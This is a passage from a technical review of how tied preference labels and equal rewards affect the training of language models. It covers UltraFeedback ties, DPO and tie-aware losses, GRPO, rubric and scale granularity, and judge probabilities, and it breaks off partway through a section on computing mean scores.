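UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by various language models. GPT-4 rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the answer's score is a weighted average of those ratings. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), each training pair uses the highest-scoring answer as "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, as "rejected".

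This rule always produces a winner, even when the scores are equal. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, counted these ties. Of the 383,000 possible pairs in UltraFeedback, 17.0% have identical scores. In UltraFeedback Binarized, the widely used version with one pair per prompt, the share is 12.1%, or about 7,400 of 61,000 pairs. Because the chosen answer has the highest score of the four, both answers in a tied pair must have the top score.

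One of these pairs answers a question about Ninette de Valois's profession. Both answers say that she was a ballet dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet in London, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. They differ mainly in word order and format, and the chosen answer ends with the line "Confidence: 95%". A model trained on this pair learns to favor the version with the confidence line, although GPT-4 did not score it higher.

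Ties are only part of the problem with such labels. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to score both answers in each pair of several public datasets. In UltraFeedback and three others, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. If 12.1% of UltraFeedback's labels are arbitrary, the reward model should disagree with about half of those, which explains only about 6 of the 20 to 30 percentage points of disagreement.

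### What DPO does with a tied pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy from before the training began. For each pair, DPO computes a margin:

margin = β × [log(P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))]

P is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, P_ref is the probability from the reference model, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The margin is positive if training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

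loss = −log σ(margin), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each update pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, with strength β × σ(−margin). At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every push has strength β/2. The push weakens as the margin grows, but never reaches zero or changes direction.

The formula doesn't include the judge's scores, so a pair that GPT-4 scored 8.5 and 8.5 gets the same initial push as a pair it scored 9 and 2. The tied pair appears with only one label, so every pass through the data pushes the model in the same direction. If the pair also appeared with the opposite label, the two pushes would cancel at a margin of zero.

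Random labels partly cancel out across thousands of tied pairs, since the longer answer, for example, will win about as often as it loses. They don't cancel out this way when a systematic rule breaks the ties. If ties go to the first answer in the file, and the file always lists model A's answers first, DPO will train the new model to write more like A.

### Discarding ties

Developers have often left ties out of the training data. Chen, Yang and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers dropped pairs with similar answers, and that Qwen2's developers paired only the most and least preferred of several answers.

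In 2024, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether this practice was justified. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They trained one model on the clear pairs and another on both kinds. For summarization, they first trained a model with DPO on all the data, and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied.

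Adding tied pairs to DPO training hurt performance. In two translation tests and one summarization test, the best models were all trained only on pairs with a clear winner. The tied pairs also kept the models closer to the reference model, as theory predicts, because the ideal margin between two equally good answers is zero.

These "ties" were near-ties, and in translation the answer with the slightly higher score was still labeled as preferred. The experiment therefore shows that pairs with little difference in quality can hurt DPO even when their labels aren't arbitrary.

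Pang, Zhu and colleagues (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 2026) found a similar pattern in UltraFeedback. They divided the pairs into three groups by score difference and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The larger the difference, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2. One possible reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers. When the answers are nearly identical, training can widen that gap while making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster.

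### Giving ties their own loss

Discarding ties also discards the information that two answers are about equally good. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which give ties their own probability. Each model provides one loss for pairs with a winner and another for ties. With m for the margin and α for log ν, the Rao–Kupper losses are:

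loss for a winner = −log σ(m − α)

loss for a tie = −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α) − log(ν² − 1)

The Davidson losses are:

loss for a winner = log(1 + e^(−m) + κe^(−m/2))

loss for a tie = log(1 + e^(−m) + κe^(−m/2)) + m/2 − log κ

The table shows the resulting push towards the first answer as a multiple of β, using the researchers' settings of ν = 3 and κ = 2. With these settings, two equally good answers tie half the time.

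| Loss | Margin −1 | Margin 0 | Margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, first answer chosen | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Rao–Kupper, first answer chosen | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Rao–Kupper, tie | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Davidson, first answer chosen | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Davidson, tie | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |

The tie losses push a tied pair's margin towards zero and have no effect if it is already zero. The order of the two answers no longer matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues report that adding ties hurt translation and summarization with DPO but not with these losses.

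TODO, the method of Guo and colleagues, uses the same formulas as the Rao–Kupper version. Its main setting is α = 0.5, which corresponds to a lower ν of about 1.65 and gives two equally good answers about a 24% chance of tying. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different shares of exact ties. The table gives the models' average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before preference training, the averages were 69.3 for Mistral-7B and 71.1 for Llama 3-8B.

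| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beats DPO in every row, but its handling of ties can't be the main reason. Its largest lead, on Mistral, occurs when the data has no ties, and adding ties raises its average by less than 0.2 points. Without ties, TODO differs from DPO only in α, which requires a larger margin for the chosen answer. Most of the benefit on Mistral therefore seems to come from how TODO treats clear pairs.

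The DPO results for Mistral contradict the earlier finding that ties hurt, because the model scored more than 4 points higher with 10% or 20% ties than with none. DPO without ties may have damaged the model's general abilities, since its average score fell below the starting point, and ties may have kept the model closer to the reference model. But the score fell again at 30% ties, and Llama 3 showed no such benefit, so the pattern may instead reflect unstable training.

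Guo and colleagues also tested how well the trained Mistral models predicted preferences. When 20% of the UltraFeedback training pairs were ties, DPO's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.0% and TODO's from 77.2% to 76.4%. The test had only 1,500 pairs, so chance could explain differences of this size. Part of any loss could also come from having fewer clear examples, because the total number of training pairs stayed the same and each tie replaced a clear pair.

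On human votes from Chatbot Arena, including 17% ties raised TODO's accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5% at α = 0.1, but the gain was only 0.3 points at α = 0.5. If the gain is real, ties declared by people may be more informative than equal scores from GPT-4, because people can tie two answers only by deciding that neither is better.

### Correcting labels during training

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, take a different approach, which doesn't require the developer to know which pairs are tied. Their method begins with ordinary DPO. It then compares each pair's margin with the recent average, and uses the result to divide the pair's weight among three possibilities:

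- **The label is right.** A margin well above average supports this, and the method applies the normal DPO loss.
- **The label is reversed.** A margin well below average supports this, and the method applies the DPO loss with the answers swapped.
- **The pair is a tie.** A margin near the average supports this, and the method applies a loss that pulls the margin towards zero.

To test the method on ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose scores were equal. They trained new models with PLC-DPO, with DPO and with RE-PO, another method for unreliable labels. The table shows average win rates against the DPO model trained on the same data, across three sets of prompts.

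| Injected ties | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

PLC-DPO's lead grows from about 8 points to 18. The small dip at 10% is probably noise, since one of the three prompt sets has only 80 prompts, and PLC-DPO's results on it had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training runs in a separate test. The overall rise is less likely to be noise, but every win rate is measured against a DPO model trained on the same ties, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise comes from DPO getting worse.

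The first row probably also contains ties, since 12.1% of the pairs in UltraFeedback Binarized are already tied. If the injected ties replaced pairs at random, the true share of ties in the last row would be about 38%.

PLC-DPO may do well on tied data without recognizing many ties. Cho and colleagues used a model trained on the original data to compute weights for the pairs in the 30% set. The average weight for a tie was 0.094 on injected ties and 0.084 on other pairs, so the method barely told them apart. The weight for a reversed label differed more, at 0.194 on injected ties and 0.127 on other pairs. The normal and reversed losses push in opposite directions, so giving weight to both weakens the total push on a tied pair even if the method doesn't identify it as a tie.

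Results from removing parts of the method on the original data are consistent with this. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with DPO, averaged across four prompt sets. It won 57.6% without the loss for ties and 51.6% without the loss for reversed labels.

The tie experiment doesn't include the most obvious alternative, which is to delete the equal-score pairs and run ordinary DPO on the rest. If the scores are available, finding exact ties takes one line of code. A method like PLC-DPO is more attractive when a dataset records only the labels, or when many labels are wrong for other reasons.

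### When tied pairs help

Tied pairs can also be useful if the training doesn't treat one answer as worse. Pang and colleagues tested this with MixDPO. They first trained with DPO on UltraFeedback's clear pairs, ordered from the largest difference in score to the smallest. They then used the remaining 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answer and leaves out the rejected one.

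These 7,387 pairs, about 12.1% of 61,000, were apparently the exact ties, since the cutoff was a difference of less than 0.5 points and the smallest nonzero difference in the data is 0.5. Imitating the chosen answer in a tied pair is reasonable because both answers had the highest score of the four.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, half credit for ties | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
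|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 31.2% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 26.3% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 15.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 20.5% | 5.55 |

MixDPO did better in five of the six comparisons, but the Llama model lost 5 points on Arena-Hard. Ordering the pairs and fine-tuning both contributed to the gains on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning also counteracted DPO's tendency to produce long answers, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training stage rather than from the tied pairs.

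Extending the same treatment to clear pairs did not work. When Pang and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 1, the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 14.4% to 6.5%, below plain DPO. A cutoff of 1.5 lowered it to 3.8%. Even a half-point difference in GPT-4's scores therefore seems to give DPO useful information.

Developers can also create ties on purpose, to stop a model from relying on features that are irrelevant to quality. For example, if longer answers usually win in the training data, DPO may teach the model that length itself is good. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because longer answers will usually win there too. To create a tie, developers pair two answers of equal quality that differ in the irrelevant feature, and label each one the winner half the time. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger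 and others, 2026) showed that adding such ties to DPO training reduces reliance on these features.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, examine which built ties help most. Averaged over both labels, the push on a built tie is:

push towards a zero margin = (β/2) × tanh(m/2)

The push from a tie is zero if the model already treats the two answers equally, and it grows with the model's margin between them. The researchers therefore suggest first training a model on the original pairs, then measuring its margin on each candidate tie and keeping the ties with the largest margins in either direction.

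The researchers tested this on a small Llama model that chose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some random variation determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the building's age, were only correlated with better hotels in the training data. To build a tie, the researchers copied the better hotel's profile and replaced those seven details with another hotel's. The test data reversed the correlation, so a model that relied on the seven details would often choose wrongly. With 500 ties, the model was right 92.1% of the time when the ties had the largest margins and 74.6% when they were picked at random.

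In a second task, the safer of two answers was always better, but it usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Here the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Both tasks are artificial, and neither involves answer length. The method also requires reliably changing one feature without affecting quality, which is much harder for ordinary chatbot answers than for hotel profiles.

A tie from a coarse scale can hide a real difference in quality. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 8.4 and is 300 words long, while answer B has a true quality of 7.6 and is 200 words long. A judge that gives whole numbers scores both 8. Training the model to treat them as equal would discourage it from favoring the extra length, but also from favoring the better content. In a built tie, the content is equally good by design, so the model learns only to stop favoring the irrelevant feature.

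The same objection applies to the Rao–Kupper, Davidson and TODO losses when the ties come from a coarse judge. On RewardBench, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs even though every pair had a preferred answer. A tie loss would train the model to be indifferent between the two answers in each of those pairs. Discarding the tied pairs wastes the comparisons but avoids training the model on false labels.

### Equal rewards in reinforcement learning

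Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that needs no preference pairs. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a judge or a program gives each one a reward. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages for several groups of four answers, ignoring ε.

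| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

When all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the prompt about which answers are better. This wastes computation, but it is less harmful than an arbitrary DPO label, which can push the model in the wrong direction.

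The second and third rows show a less obvious problem. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so an answer that is one step better on a ten-point scale gets the same advantage as one that is eight steps better. (The table uses the population standard deviation. With the sample version, the advantages in both rows would be −0.5 and +1.5.)

This makes random variation in a judge's scores harmful to training. Suppose a judge scores four equally good answers, and each independently has a 90% chance of getting 0.8 and a 10% chance of getting 0.9. All four scores are the same in about 66% of such groups. In the other 34%, the model gets a full-size signal to prefer some answers over others, although none is better. A coarse scale can therefore hide real differences in some groups and exaggerate meaningless ones in others.

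Groups with equal rewards are common. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models to answer questions by searching the web. The basic reward measured how closely the words of the final answer matched a known correct answer, with a penalty for bad formatting. Between 41% and 48% of groups had equal rewards, mostly because the answers were all completely right or all completely wrong. These figures measure how often GRPO loses its signal, but not how often a language-model judge causes the loss, because the basic reward didn't use a judge.

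The ARBOR method adds a judge to distinguish between answers with the same result. ARBOR keeps a collection of criteria for good searching, such as stopping only when there is enough evidence. For each group, the judge compares some of the searches in pairs on two of these criteria, and ARBOR adds the results to the basic reward with a weight of 0.1. The table also includes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out groups with equal rewards.

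| Model | Equal-reward groups, basic reward | Equal-reward groups, with judge | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, DAPO | Accuracy, ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5% | 30.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7% | 23.4% | 56.9% | 56.7% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.0% | 32.5% | 60.8% | 59.1% | 62.8% |

Discarding the equal-reward groups did not consistently help, while adding information about the searches improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points over GRPO. The gain may not come entirely from breaking ties, since the judge's scores also change the rewards in other groups.

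The small weight of 0.1 does not always limit the influence of a bad judge. If the basic rewards in a group are all equal, only the judge's scores vary, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the judge's scores determine the whole signal for that group. ARBOR limits the problem by ignoring a criterion when its scores barely differ within the group, but larger differences caused by a judge's mistakes still count in full.

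Equal rewards also occur when a judge scores answers against a rubric. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, studied a Qwen3-8B model that alternates between answering prompts and writing the rubrics used to judge those answers. They examined groups of answers to the same 100 prompts at five points in training.

| Training step | Answer groups with equal rewards |
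|---|---|
| 200 | 32% |
| 400 | 27% |
| 600 | 27% |
| 800 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 44% |

With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the differences up to step 800 could easily be due to chance. The rise to 44% is probably real. It could mean that the answers became more alike, that the rubrics became worse at telling them apart, or both.

These figures apply only to groups of answers. The study also uses GRPO to improve the model's rubric writing, with each group made up of several candidate rubrics for the same prompt. A rubric's reward depends on how well it separates two answers, so the share of answer groups with equal rewards does not directly measure how often rubric groups have equal rewards.

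Chen, Jiang and colleagues propose RACE, a method that treats the possible causes of tied rewards differently. When the rewards in a group are nearly the same, RACE checks how similar the answers are in wording and meaning. It drops the group from training if the answers are alike. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the cause, saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and later trains the model to write rubrics that separate them. In their tests, RACE beat the best fixed-schedule method on all eight tasks.

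For exact ties, however, this procedure again produces arbitrary labels. If all the answers in a group have the same score, a fixed rule decides which one counts as the highest and which as the lowest. A new rubric then gets the maximum reward if it scores the "highest" answer at least 0.05 points above the "lowest", and the minimum reward if it does the reverse. The original scores don't show which answer is better, so RACE may reward a rubric for ranking them the wrong way round.

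## Does a finer scale or a more detailed rubric remove the ties?

A finer scale or a longer rubric usually reduces ties, but neither removes them all, and having fewer ties doesn't guarantee better choices. Ties can remain because a judge may keep using the same few numbers on a finer scale, and two answers can meet the same number of criteria however long the rubric is.

### More levels on the scale

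Going from five levels to ten clearly reduced ties for the 12 judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested, but much finer scales reduce ties less reliably. Wang and colleagues had their judges score the RewardBench answers from 1 to 99 as well as from 1 to 9. The table shows ties in each judge's most likely score and in its mean score rounded to a whole number. Ties count as half correct in the accuracy figures.

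| Judge and score | Tie rate, 1–9 | Tie rate, 1–99 | Accuracy, 1–9 | Accuracy, 1–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 17% | 20% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, rounded mean | 16% | 3% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most likely score | 35% | 24% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rounded mean | 26% | 7% | 75.0% | 78.5% |

When the scale had 99 levels instead of 9, GPT-4o's highest-probability scores tied slightly more often and were less accurate. This may be because the model strongly favors a few numbers, such as multiples of five.

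Llama's most likely scores tied much less often on the longer scale but were no more accurate. The figures imply that Llama was right on about 84% of the pairs it decided on the short scale and 79% on the long one. So either the extra decisions were no better than coin flips, or the longer scale made other decisions worse. The result also depends on the data. On MT-Bench pairs where all the human raters agreed, the longer scale raised the accuracy of Llama's most likely scores by 3.2 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 2.1.

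The rounded mean benefits more consistently, because rounding to one of 99 values discards less of the information in the judge's probabilities. For GPT-4o, 13% of pairs stopped being ties and accuracy rose by 1.3 points. If nothing else changed, GPT-4o got about 60% of those pairs right (0.13 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.013). The same calculation gives about 68% for Llama. The judges' verdicts on these former ties are better than chance but much less reliable than their other verdicts.

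### Rounding scores that were already coarse

Landesberg tested the opposite change by rounding a judge's 0–100 scores to 20 levels. On 3,741 prompts, the tie rate went from 65.1% to 65.2%, and recovery stayed at 20.7%. The rounding merged few scores because the judge already used only about 20 values.

Landesberg concludes that coarse scores don't fully explain poor selection. That may be true, but this test can't show it, because it compares one coarse set of scores with another. A fair test would start with finer scores, as Landesberg's simulation did. The small loss in that simulation suggests that 20 levels can be enough if the judge spreads its scores across them.

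Giving a judge a finer scale doesn't necessarily make it spread out its scores. The table-recognition experiment showed that even telling the judge to use the full range may not reduce ties.

### Changing the range

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) appears to favor short scales, but it measures how well model scores agree with human scores, not whether a finer scale removes ties. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on each of three scales. The researchers then compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the two averages match on every item.

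| Scale | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 |

The best scale varied by task. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for MT-Bench and on the 0–100 scale for STS-B, a sentence-similarity benchmark. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so these differences are uncertain.

The raters could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment tests the effect of the scale's range, not the number of levels available to the judge.

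A judge can also agree closely with people's scores and still fail to tell answers apart. Suppose people give two answers 4.1 and 4.3. A judge that gives both 4.2 can't choose between them, while one that gives 3.1 and 3.3 agrees less well with people but picks the better answer.

The weak result for 0–10 may come partly from the human raters, who also changed scales. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed.

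Changing the scale can also change the judgments. Li and colleagues converted all scores to a common range and compared each model's scores across the three scales. Averaged across the models, agreement was about 0.94 or better on STS-B but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B's figure was 0.48. Some of the disagreement is random variation, since the models ran at a temperature of 1. Even so, when a new scale separates two tied answers, it may have changed the judgments rather than revealed a preference that the old scale hid.

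### How often rubric totals tie

A rubric with ten yes/no criteria gives 11 possible totals, but answers don't spread evenly across them. Suppose a rubric has m equally weighted criteria, and each answer meets each criterion independently with probability p. The chance that two answers tie is:

P(tie) = Σ [C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m−k)]², summed over k from 0 to m

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k criteria out of m. The expression in square brackets is the chance that one answer meets exactly k criteria, and its square is the chance that both do. With five criteria and p = 0.8, an answer has a 33% chance of meeting all five, a 41% chance of meeting four and a 20% chance of meeting three. Adding the squares of these probabilities and of the smaller ones for two or fewer criteria gives a 32% chance of a tie.

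| Chance of meeting each criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 40 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 22% | 16% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 64% | 46% | 31% | 21% |

Adding criteria to a rubric reduces ties, but with diminishing returns. For a long rubric with m criteria, each met with probability p, the tie rate is roughly 1 / (2√(πmp(1 − p))), so halving it takes about four times as many criteria. Easy criteria are a bigger problem, since ten criteria that good answers meet 95% of the time produce more ties than five that they meet 80% of the time.

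Giving the criteria unequal points breaks some of these ties, but only between answers that meet different criteria. With ten criteria and p = 0.8, two answers get identical verdicts on every criterion only 2% of the time, so unequal points could in principle break nearly all the ties. With p = 0.95, 37% of pairs get identical verdicts, and no choice of points can separate those pairs.

If three pass/fail criteria are worth 1, 2 and 4 points, every combination of verdicts has a different total. But the 4-point criterion then counts for more than the other two together, which may not reflect what makes an answer good. With the more natural weights of 3 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 1 for style, an answer that is only accurate ties with one that is complete and well written but inaccurate.

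### What dependence between criteria changes

Real criteria are not independent, and dependence can raise or lower the tie rate. If some answers are better overall and meet more of the criteria, the totals spread out. For example, if all 11 totals on a ten-criterion rubric are equally likely, two answers tie only 9% of the time, compared with 18% for independent criteria with p = 0.5. These distinctions are useful because they reflect overall quality. But if the ten criteria are so similar that an answer meets all or none of them, they work like a single criterion, and half of all pairs tie.

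Ties also increase when all the answers to a prompt meet or miss the same criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) measured this on four sets of rubrics with answers from three models. Between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group of answers to the same prompt. If six of ten criteria don't distinguish the answers, only four can break a tie. Even if two answers each have an independent 50% chance of meeting each of those four, they tie 27% of the time.

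A good rubric for selection therefore needs criteria that some candidates meet and others miss. A criterion that every candidate meets may still be important, for example because it checks for a dangerous error, but it can't help choose among them.

### Longer rubrics in practice

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that more detailed rubrics break ties in useful ways. The researchers collected answers from eight models to 700 questions on health, finance, law and research. Several rubric writers produced criteria for each question, and Qwen3.5-27B judged whether each answer met them. The researchers then compared the resulting rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. The table shows five of the rubric writers, including one of the models the researchers trained for the task.

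| Rubric writer | Average length, in tokens | Rank correlation with expert rubric | Pairs ordered the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricARROW-8B | 109 | 0.22 | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 286 | 0.16 | 42% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 348 | 0.37 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 647 | 0.43 | 58% |
| GenRubric-8B | 1,253 | 0.45 | 61% |

RubricARROW's rankings correlate positively with the experts' but match them on only 27% of pairs. That makes sense only if RubricARROW ties many pairs and the ties count as failures. If the expert rubrics rarely tied, these figures and the published values of Kendall's tau-b suggest that RubricARROW tied very roughly 60% of pairs and GenRubric-8B about 12%. Both would then be right on about two-thirds of the pairs they decided. GenRubric-8B, which has the more detailed rubric, decided many more pairs with no apparent loss of accuracy.

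Longer rubrics don't always rank answers better, since Qwen3-14B-Base wrote longer rubrics than RubricARROW but had a lower rank correlation. Detailed rubrics are also less reliable when the answers are close in quality. When Chen, Li and colleagues kept only the three best answers to each question, GenRubric-8B's rank correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.21.

GenRubric's training includes small rewards for criteria that separate answers and a penalty for criteria that give the same verdicts as others. When the weight on how well individual criteria separate answers rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the rank correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.41. Criteria that separate answers more sharply are therefore not always the ones experts care about.

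The same judge model applied both the generated and the expert rubrics, so the results show how closely the generated criteria resemble the experts', but not whether the judge applied them correctly.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Scoring each criterion separately can remove all ties, but the ranking may still be poor. Chen and colleagues describe a contest on judging research reports in which the team SCUNLP scored about 20 criteria per report and combined the scores using the rubric's weights, which left no ties. The table compares SCUNLP's overall accuracy with that of three other teams and a standard model.

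| Entry | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RSLIR (1st of 8 teams) | Scores for individual criteria, one quality dimension per call, averaged over two criterion orders | 78.0% |
| TMUHLLA (3rd) | One judgment of the whole report, with extra evidence to break ties | 76.2% |
| glm-4.7 (baseline) | General-purpose model | 74.1% |
| IITBHU (5th) | All criteria in one call | 73.8% |
| SCUNLP (6th) | Each criterion scored separately | 72.3% |

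The contest counted a tie as correct only if the human scores also tied, which should have favored a method without ties. SCUNLP still finished below the baseline. It ranked first on readability, but for that criterion it also used a statistical model of the report's structure. The results show that removing ties isn't enough to produce a good ranking, but not that separate scoring made SCUNLP worse, because the teams used different judge models and prompts.

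RSLIR found that reversing the order of the criteria changed its scores far more than repeating the same prompt did. Without a correction, a small difference between two rubric totals may depend on that order.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares the two ways of judging more directly. Three language models judged 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request. The researchers scored both sets of verdicts, and those of Jev, a cheaper model that returns only probabilities, against human labels. When judging one criterion at a time, the language models were significantly more accurate than Jev in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another 4. With the whole rubric, the counts were 3 and 4.

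The choice of method therefore made little difference to how the language models compared with Jev, but separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for two of the models and 1.2 times as much for the third. The study didn't measure ties between total scores.

The usual argument for scoring each quality in a separate request is that it limits the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. If an elegant style also makes a judge more generous on accuracy and completeness, the totals will spread out, which could reduce ties, but the differences will partly reflect style, counted several times.

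### Weights from item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score tests, offers a way to separate answers with equal point totals. Yazdani and colleagues apply it to rubrics. They give each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z then meets the criterion with probability:

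P(met) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A small neural network predicts a and b from the prompt and the text of the criterion. The method then finds the quality that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, by choosing the z that maximizes:

Σ log P(verdict on each criterion, given z) − z² / (2σ²)

The last term comes from assuming that quality varies around 0 with standard deviation σ. It keeps the estimate finite when an answer meets every criterion or none.

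Suppose two criteria carry equal points, and a and σ are both 1. An answer that meets only the harder criterion ties on points with one that meets only the easier criterion, but their estimated qualities can differ.

| Difficulties of the two criteria | Meets only the harder one | Meets only the easier one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −2 and 0 | −0.62 | −0.43 |

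An answer of average quality would meet the harder criterion in the first row only 2% of the time, so meeting it is strong evidence of quality. The same answer would meet the easier criterion in the last row 98% of the time, so missing that one is strong evidence of poor quality. The method gives the most weight to surprising verdicts, whether passes or failures, and these could also be the judge's mistakes.

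The choice of curve also affects ties. Yazdani and colleagues prove that replacing Φ with a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape, makes the order of the answers depend only on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria each answer meets. With this curve, if every criterion has the same discrimination, answers that meet the same number of criteria always tie. In a test with equal discriminations, the normal curve separated 83.3% of pairs that met the same number of criteria on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science dataset, while the logistic curve separated none. The two curves fit the observed verdicts almost equally well, so the data only weakly support the normal curve's ordering of these pairs.

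The full method removed fewer ties than those percentages suggest, because many answers already had different point totals or had identical verdicts on every criterion. In groups of eight answers, the tie rate fell from 5.8% to 3.6% on the medical data and from 20.6% to 19.1% on the science data.

Yazdani and colleagues also tested whether the estimated quality could predict a verdict it hadn't used. They hid one criterion at a time and used the other verdicts to predict which answers met it. For a given criterion, the method ranked an answer that met it above one that didn't 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The plain average of the other verdicts did equally well, so on this test the new weights didn't help identify the better answers. They did improve predictions across different criteria, mainly because the network could identify which criteria were hard.

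The effects on training were mixed. When trained using GRPO with the new scores, Qwen3.5-4B met 75.1% of the rubric criteria on average across four datasets, compared with 73.4% with ordinary points. With the new scores, the average was 0.2 percentage points lower for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 higher for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run. The gain for Qwen3.5-4B may have little to do with ties, because the method also changes the score gaps between answers whose point totals already differed.

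## Can the judge's probabilities or repeated scoring separate tied answers?

The judge's probabilities or repeated scoring can often separate tied answers. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, breaks almost every tie. In the best test so far, this mean score ranked the better answer higher in about 70% of the pairs it untied. If a developer can't see the probabilities, averaging several scores for the same answer is a rough substitute, but it takes several times as much compute.

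### How to compute a mean score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Ask the judge for a score in a fixed format, and find the position where the number appears. With small models, Wang and colleagues write the start of the reply themselves, so that the next token should be the score.
2. Read the probability of each allowed score at that position.
3. Divide each probability by their total, so that they add up to 1.
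4. Multiply each score by its probability and add the results.

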